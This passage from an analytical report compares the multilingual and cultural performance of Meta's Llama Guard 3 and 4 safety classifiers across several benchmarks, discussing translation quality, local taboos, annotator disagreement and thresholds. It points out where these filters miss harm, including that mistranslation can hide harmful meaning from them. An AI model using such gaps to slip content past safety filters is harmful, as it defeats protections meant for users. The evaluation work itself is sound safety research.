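| Arabic | 64.1 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 46.8 |
| Eight others, average | 68.2 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 52.2 |

Llama Guard 4 trails Llama Guard 3 by about 3 points on English answers and by 7 to 16 points in the other languages. In Meta's own figures from 2025, by contrast, the two versions were level outside English and Llama Guard 4 was ahead in English.

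Policy mismatch could explain why an outside test ranks the two versions differently in English, but it can't easily explain why Llama Guard 4 loses another 20 points when the same answers are in Arabic. Both sets of figures come from Alibaba teams with their own guard models to promote. However, the teams used a public benchmark, and when Lin and colleagues repeated the test on answers, their scores were within about 3 points of the Qwen team's. A developer who filters answers in languages other than English has good reason to compare the two versions before upgrading.

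Meta's list of supported languages only roughly predicts these scores. Llama Guard 3 did better on Russian answers than on French, Spanish or Italian ones, although Meta doesn't list Russian. The last row of the table averages German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai with four unsupported languages, so it can't show whether Hindi and Thai lag behind.

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, translating test prompts from English into Chinese lowered Llama Guard 3's scores by 6 or 7 points. On the two datasets that appear in both languages, its scores fell from 53.8 to 46.6 and from 76.4 to 70.3. The report's overall averages are much further apart, at 79.4 for English and 45.6 for Chinese, but the English average covers seven datasets and the Chinese one only three. One of those three is the Qwen team's private collection on politically sensitive topics, where Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8. Qwen's policy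 covers false claims about historical events, for example, which none of Llama Guard's categories mentions.

### How much the translations themselves matter

The PolyGuard and Qwen teams each translated WildGuardMix's test answers into Chinese. Llama Guard 3 scored 62.8 on the PolyGuard version and 66.8 on the Qwen version, though its English scores in the same two comparisons were almost identical. Llama Guard 4 instead scored higher on the PolyGuard version, with 56.0 compared to 54.1. A gap of 3 or 4 points between English and one other language could therefore come from the translation.

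In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) checked MultiJail for translation errors. They tested whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, not whether guard models detect them, but both Yang's and Kumar's teams included MultiJail in their test sets. Native speakers rated 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found 40 poor or unintelligible translations and 66 more with notable problems. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", which a guard model should pass.

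Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was for chatbots in another language, so mistranslation is probably not the main reason for large gaps, though it matters more for small ones. If translation removed the harmful meaning from 4% of the items, recall could fall by up to 4 points, which is roughly the size of the losses Yang's team measured for Llama Guard 3.

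Zhang's team also found that 22 of 61 chatbot configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which reran MultiJail on 13 chatbots, found that the safety gap between low- and high-resource languages had largely closed for the leading ones. Llama 3.1 8B still had a gap of 17.4 points, while Llama 4 had none. Llama Guard shows nearly the opposite pattern. Version 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B, loses little on MultiJail, while version 4, built on Llama 4, drops sharply on translated answers. A chatbot's safety in a language therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well a guard model from the same family will work in that language.

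There is little evidence on how well Llama Guard works in low-resource languages. *SEALGuard* (2025) compared guard models on 266,000 prompts in ten languages, most of them Southeast Asian. An 8B Llama Guard did best among the existing models but clearly worse than the paper's own model, which was trained on data from the same benchmark.

Developers could also translate messages into English before checking them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes research on toxicity detection in which translating first beat multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. That research wasn't about Llama Guard, but the approach would suit a model that does best in English. Translation would delay every message, though, and a mistranslation could hide harm from the filter, for example by turning "hot-wiring a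 car" into "warming a car".

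## What tests built from local languages, cultures and laws show

Insulting Thailand's royal family has legal consequences, while criticizing it is legal but unacceptable to some Thais (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025, *SEA-SafeguardBench*). A test set translated from English is unlikely to contain a prompt that depends on this difference, or on a local slur, taboo or stereotype. PolyGuard's benchmark uses Llama Guard's own harm categories, so its results also can't reveal a category that Meta left out.

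Several teams have tried to fill this gap with tests based on local material, but the share of the text written by local people varies widely.

### Rules for ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. Meta supports none of these languages. It started from English questions written by health workers, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

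For each question on a local topic, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in that country. Two other language models then wrote a pair of conversations, one in which the chatbot follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one of them. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and the team dropped translations that scored low on an automatic quality check. Native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages.

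| F1 | All in English | Conversation translated, rules in English | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |

Llama Guard 3's score drops almost 13 points between the first column and the last, but its English score is already low. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model of the same size and family, scored 96.2 in English, so a model like that can evidently apply the rules. Llama Guard 3's low English score probably comes from Meta's training on a fixed list of harms rather than from a lack of knowledge about Africa, since a chatbot can break one of these rules without doing anything on Meta's list.

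Abdullahi and colleagues describe Llama Guard 3 as an English-only model, but Meta lists eight languages for it. The mistake doesn't affect the scores. The results for individual languages are less reliable, because Nyanja has only 39 test examples and Luganda 74.

### Prompts by Southeast Asian writers

Native speakers did more of the writing for SEA-SafeguardBench. Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 students who speak Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai or Vietnamese. Thai is the only one of these languages that Meta supports. SEA-SafeguardBench contains requests to a chatbot, each in both English and a local language, whereas RabakBench, an earlier Singaporean test, mostly contains people talking to each other because its prompts came from online forums.

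It has three parts. For the general part, the students edited machine translations of items from English test sets. For the local-topics part, they chose subjects such as festivals, foods and public figures, and wrote a harmless and a harmful prompt about each. The taboo part starts from lists of things not to do in each country. A language model turned these into requests for articles, posts or instructions, and four annotators labeled each request.

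The table gives AUPRC for prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. "Local" is the average over the seven languages.

| Part | Share harmful | Llama Guard 3: English | Local | Llama Guard 4: English | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 58% | 93.9 | 90.4 | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| Local topics | 50% | 97.3 | 95.7 | 94.6 | 84.7 |
| Taboos | 22% | 56.7 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 32.4 |

Llama Guard 3 does very well on the local topics, and its score drops by less than two points outside English. Unfamiliar festivals and politicians don't seem to affect it much when the harm is obvious. Both versions do far worse on taboos, partly because the score depends on the share of harmful prompts, which is lower there. Random guessing would get about 50 on the local topics and 22 on the taboos.

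The published F1 scores and false positive rates imply that, at the default threshold, Llama Guard 3 caught about 60% of the harmful local-topic prompts in English and 54% in the local languages. For Thailand, it caught only 32% in English and 36% in Thai. Poor Thai can't be the main reason for these low rates, since Llama Guard 3 did slightly better in Thai than in English. Most of the other models also did worst on the English prompts from Thailand, where the annotators seem to have counted fairly mild requests as harmful. For example, Llama Guard 3 missed a request for a post insisting that a sky lantern festival doesn't disturb flights, and a question about how to scold subordinates rudely.

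High AUPRC with low recall means the model usually scores harmful prompts above harmless ones, but often too low to block them. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's F1 across the benchmark peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, far below the usual 0.5. A developer in Thailand could probably catch many more harmful prompts by lowering the threshold.

Llama Guard 4 has a different problem. It wrongly flags many acceptable prompts in some languages, and a lower threshold would make this worse. On the general part, Llama Guard 3's false positive rate stays between 11% and 15% in every language. Llama Guard 4's is 9% in English and 11% in Thai, but 36% in Burmese and 45% in Tamil. On the taboo prompts, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 90% of the acceptable ones in Tamil, compared with 11% of the same prompts in English. The labels are identical in both languages, so this looks like a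 failure to handle Tamil.

Much the same team later trained a competing model on about 870,000 synthetic examples per language (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026, *SEA-Guard*). They also retested Llama Guard 3 and got slightly different results from before. In the local languages, their largest model scored 99.0 on local topics and 61.7 on taboos, while Llama Guard 3 scored 95.6 and 44.1. A score of 61.7 after so much regional training suggests that the taboo prompts are hard for some reason besides a lack of local data.

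### When the annotators disagree

A likely reason is that annotators from the same country often disagreed about the taboo prompts. They could label each prompt safe, sensitive or harmful, and the researchers used "sensitive" whenever no label had a majority. Just over half of the prompts were labelled sensitive. Guard models have no such label, so the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful.

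That choice has a large effect on the scores. On English prompts about Myanmar, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 16.9, which Tasawong and colleagues treat as a sign that the model lacks knowledge of Burmese culture. But only 8 of those 215 prompts were harmful. Llama Guard 3 caught five of them and wrongly flagged about 45 others, nearly all of them sensitive. Without the sensitive prompts, its F1 is 62.5. One of the prompts it wrongly flagged, which annotators had labeled safe, asked for a newsletter proposing that people may touch Buddhist monks without asking.

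When a safe prompt received an answer that the benchmark counted as harmful, Llama Guard 3 got more than 99% of cases wrong. The same choice probably explains this result too, because annotators had called about 96% of those answers sensitive rather than harmful, by the benchmark's own counts.

Recall on the harmful prompts doesn't depend on how the researchers treated the sensitive ones. Across the seven countries, the published scores imply that Llama Guard 3 caught 169 of the 335 harmful taboo prompts in English, and about the same number in the local languages. Because it missed about half of them even in English, improving its Burmese or Tamil alone wouldn't have helped much.

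### Polish text with Meta's categories

*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, tests a local language but includes little local culture. It has 900 items in Polish, which Meta doesn't support, with 50 for each of the fourteen hazard categories and 200 safe ones. Language models wrote the questions and answers. Llama Guard then proposed a label for each item, and three annotators reviewed and corrected the labels.

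One election item suggests inventing witnesses to claim they saw a rival candidate take illegal funding, which would be harmful in any country. The test uses Meta's categories, so policy mismatch is small, but like PolyGuard's benchmark, it can't reveal categories missing from Meta's list.

| Llama Guard 3 | Polish | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 0.840 | 0.786 |
| Correct category | 0.459 | 0.561 |

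These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 of each class. Llama Guard 3 is probably about as good at detecting harm in Polish as in English. It scored higher in Polish on this test, but the labeling method probably helped it. The annotators started from its own labels, presumably for the Polish text, so any mistake they didn't correct counts as a right answer. The machine translation into English may also have made some items less clear. On a Polish translation of WildGuardMix, whose labels did not come from Llama Guard 3, it scored 0.784, against 0.789 in English.

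The category scores matter to developers who use the codes, for example to send messages about self-harm to a helpline. The Polish result is clearly worse on these scores, even though the labels favor Llama Guard. The safe-or-unsafe score fell to 0.753 when the team added typos, swapped letters and removed accents in the Polish text.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on about 6,500 Polish examples raised its score from 0.840 to 0.889. Adding much more translated data raised it to 0.938, about the same as the 0.935 scored by the team's own, much smaller Polish classifier. The training examples from the Polish project had the same kind of labels as the test, so the gain on real Polish traffic could be smaller.

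### Adapting English data to a culture

Writing and labeling local examples by hand is expensive. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe NVIDIA's attempt to produce them automatically from an English safety dataset, in eight languages. Meta supports five of these (French, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai) but not Arabic, Chinese or Japanese. The method has four steps:

1. A language model separates examples tied to a particular culture from generic ones. A question about how to rob a house is generic.
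2. A second model rewrites the cultural examples, still in English, for the target country. It changes names, foods, festivals and places but keeps the message and intent. For India, a request for a joke about Jews became one about Sardars, a term for Sikhs. Four models then vote on whether the new version is safe, and it survives only if the result matches the original label.
3. Google Translate puts the text into the target language.
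4. A filter translates the text back into English and discards it if its safety label has changed. Another model checks the quality of the translation.

The vote in the second step removes bad rewrites, but it also removes requests whose label should change between cultures, such as one that is harmless in the United States and offensive in India. The resulting data can therefore contain Indian versions of harms that English speakers already recognize, but hardly any harms that exist only in India. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that the rewriting model sometimes made only superficial changes or none at all.

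The benefit of cultural adaptation looks small in NVIDIA's results. A model trained on the adapted data averaged 82.8 across eight sets of test scores, compared with 81.7 for a version trained on plain translations. NVIDIA's final model, which was also trained on synthetic jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards), averaged about 84.2. PolyGuard, which relies mostly on translated data, averaged 83.1. Llama Guard 3 and 4 scored much lower, at 63.9 and 57.8.

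Meta objects to such comparisons because a score depends on whose policy the test follows, and the objection has some merit here. NVIDIA labeled its data by its own list of harms, and the average includes RTP-LX and XSafety, on which Llama Guard 3 scored poorly even in English. Most of these teams also have their own guard model to promote, although UbuntuGuard doesn't offer one. But a difference in policy can't explain why Llama Guard 4 flags so many more harmless prompts in Tamil than in English, or why it trails Llama Guard 3 by so much in Southeast Asian languages.

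### Three reasons for missing a local harm

Sometimes Llama Guard misses a local harm because none of its categories covers it. The guidelines for the local-topics prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench closely follow Meta's list of harm categories but add taboo and misinformation. Meta's list has no category for taboos and covers misinformation only about elections. Annotators considered a question about how to violate Myanmar's alms-giving traditions obviously harmful, but Llama Guard 3 labeled it safe. That label was arguably correct under Meta's policy, and more training in Burmese wouldn't change that unless the training also changed the policy.

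In other cases, Llama Guard has a relevant category but doesn't recognize what the text refers to. The sky lantern prompt may be an example. Meta's category for specialized advice includes claims that dangerous activities are safe, but applying it to this prompt requires knowing that lanterns can endanger aircraft. Local training data should help, and a lower threshold might too. The evidence that this failure is common is weaker than the papers suggest, given how well Llama Guard 3 ranks prompts about local topics.

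People in the same country sometimes disagree on the right verdict. A developer must then choose a policy or send the message to a human reviewer. Llama Guard's scores are little help in finding these messages. Tasawong and colleagues expected sensitive items to score in the middle of the range, but the three models they examined, including Llama Guard 3, usually rated them clearly safe or clearly harmful.

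### Writing local rules into the prompt

A developer could add the missing local rules to the list of harms in Llama Guard's input, but the results so far suggest that this works only if the rules are specific and the model is good at following new rules.

Tasawong and colleagues gave three general-purpose models a vague instruction to consider the cultural norms of the country concerned. Such an instruction doesn't help much if the model hasn't learned those norms. On the taboo prompts in local languages, a model with extensive Southeast Asian training gained 7.3 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 2.7 and GPT-4o lost 1.5.

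UbuntuGuard's rules state the expected behavior explicitly, and general-purpose models followed them very well in English. Those scores may overstate how well the method works, because language models wrote both the rules and the violations. The models did worse when the conversations were in African languages, and most did worse still when the rules were translated too. The score of the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's guard model for custom rules, fell from 81.5 to 52.0 when the rules were translated. Machine translation may have garbled some of the rules, but keeping them in English seems safer with most models.

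Llama Guard 3 did poorly even with everything in English. Its score fell by 7 points when only the language of the rules changed, which suggests that it received the rules but made limited use of them. Yang's team had already found that giving Llama Guard 3 a dataset's own policy could help more in English than in other languages. UbuntuGuard used a prompt set-up from DynaGuard, another guard model for custom rules, and this set-up may not have suited Llama Guard. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would add a local law or taboo to Llama Guard's own numbered list, with a short definition and a few examples.
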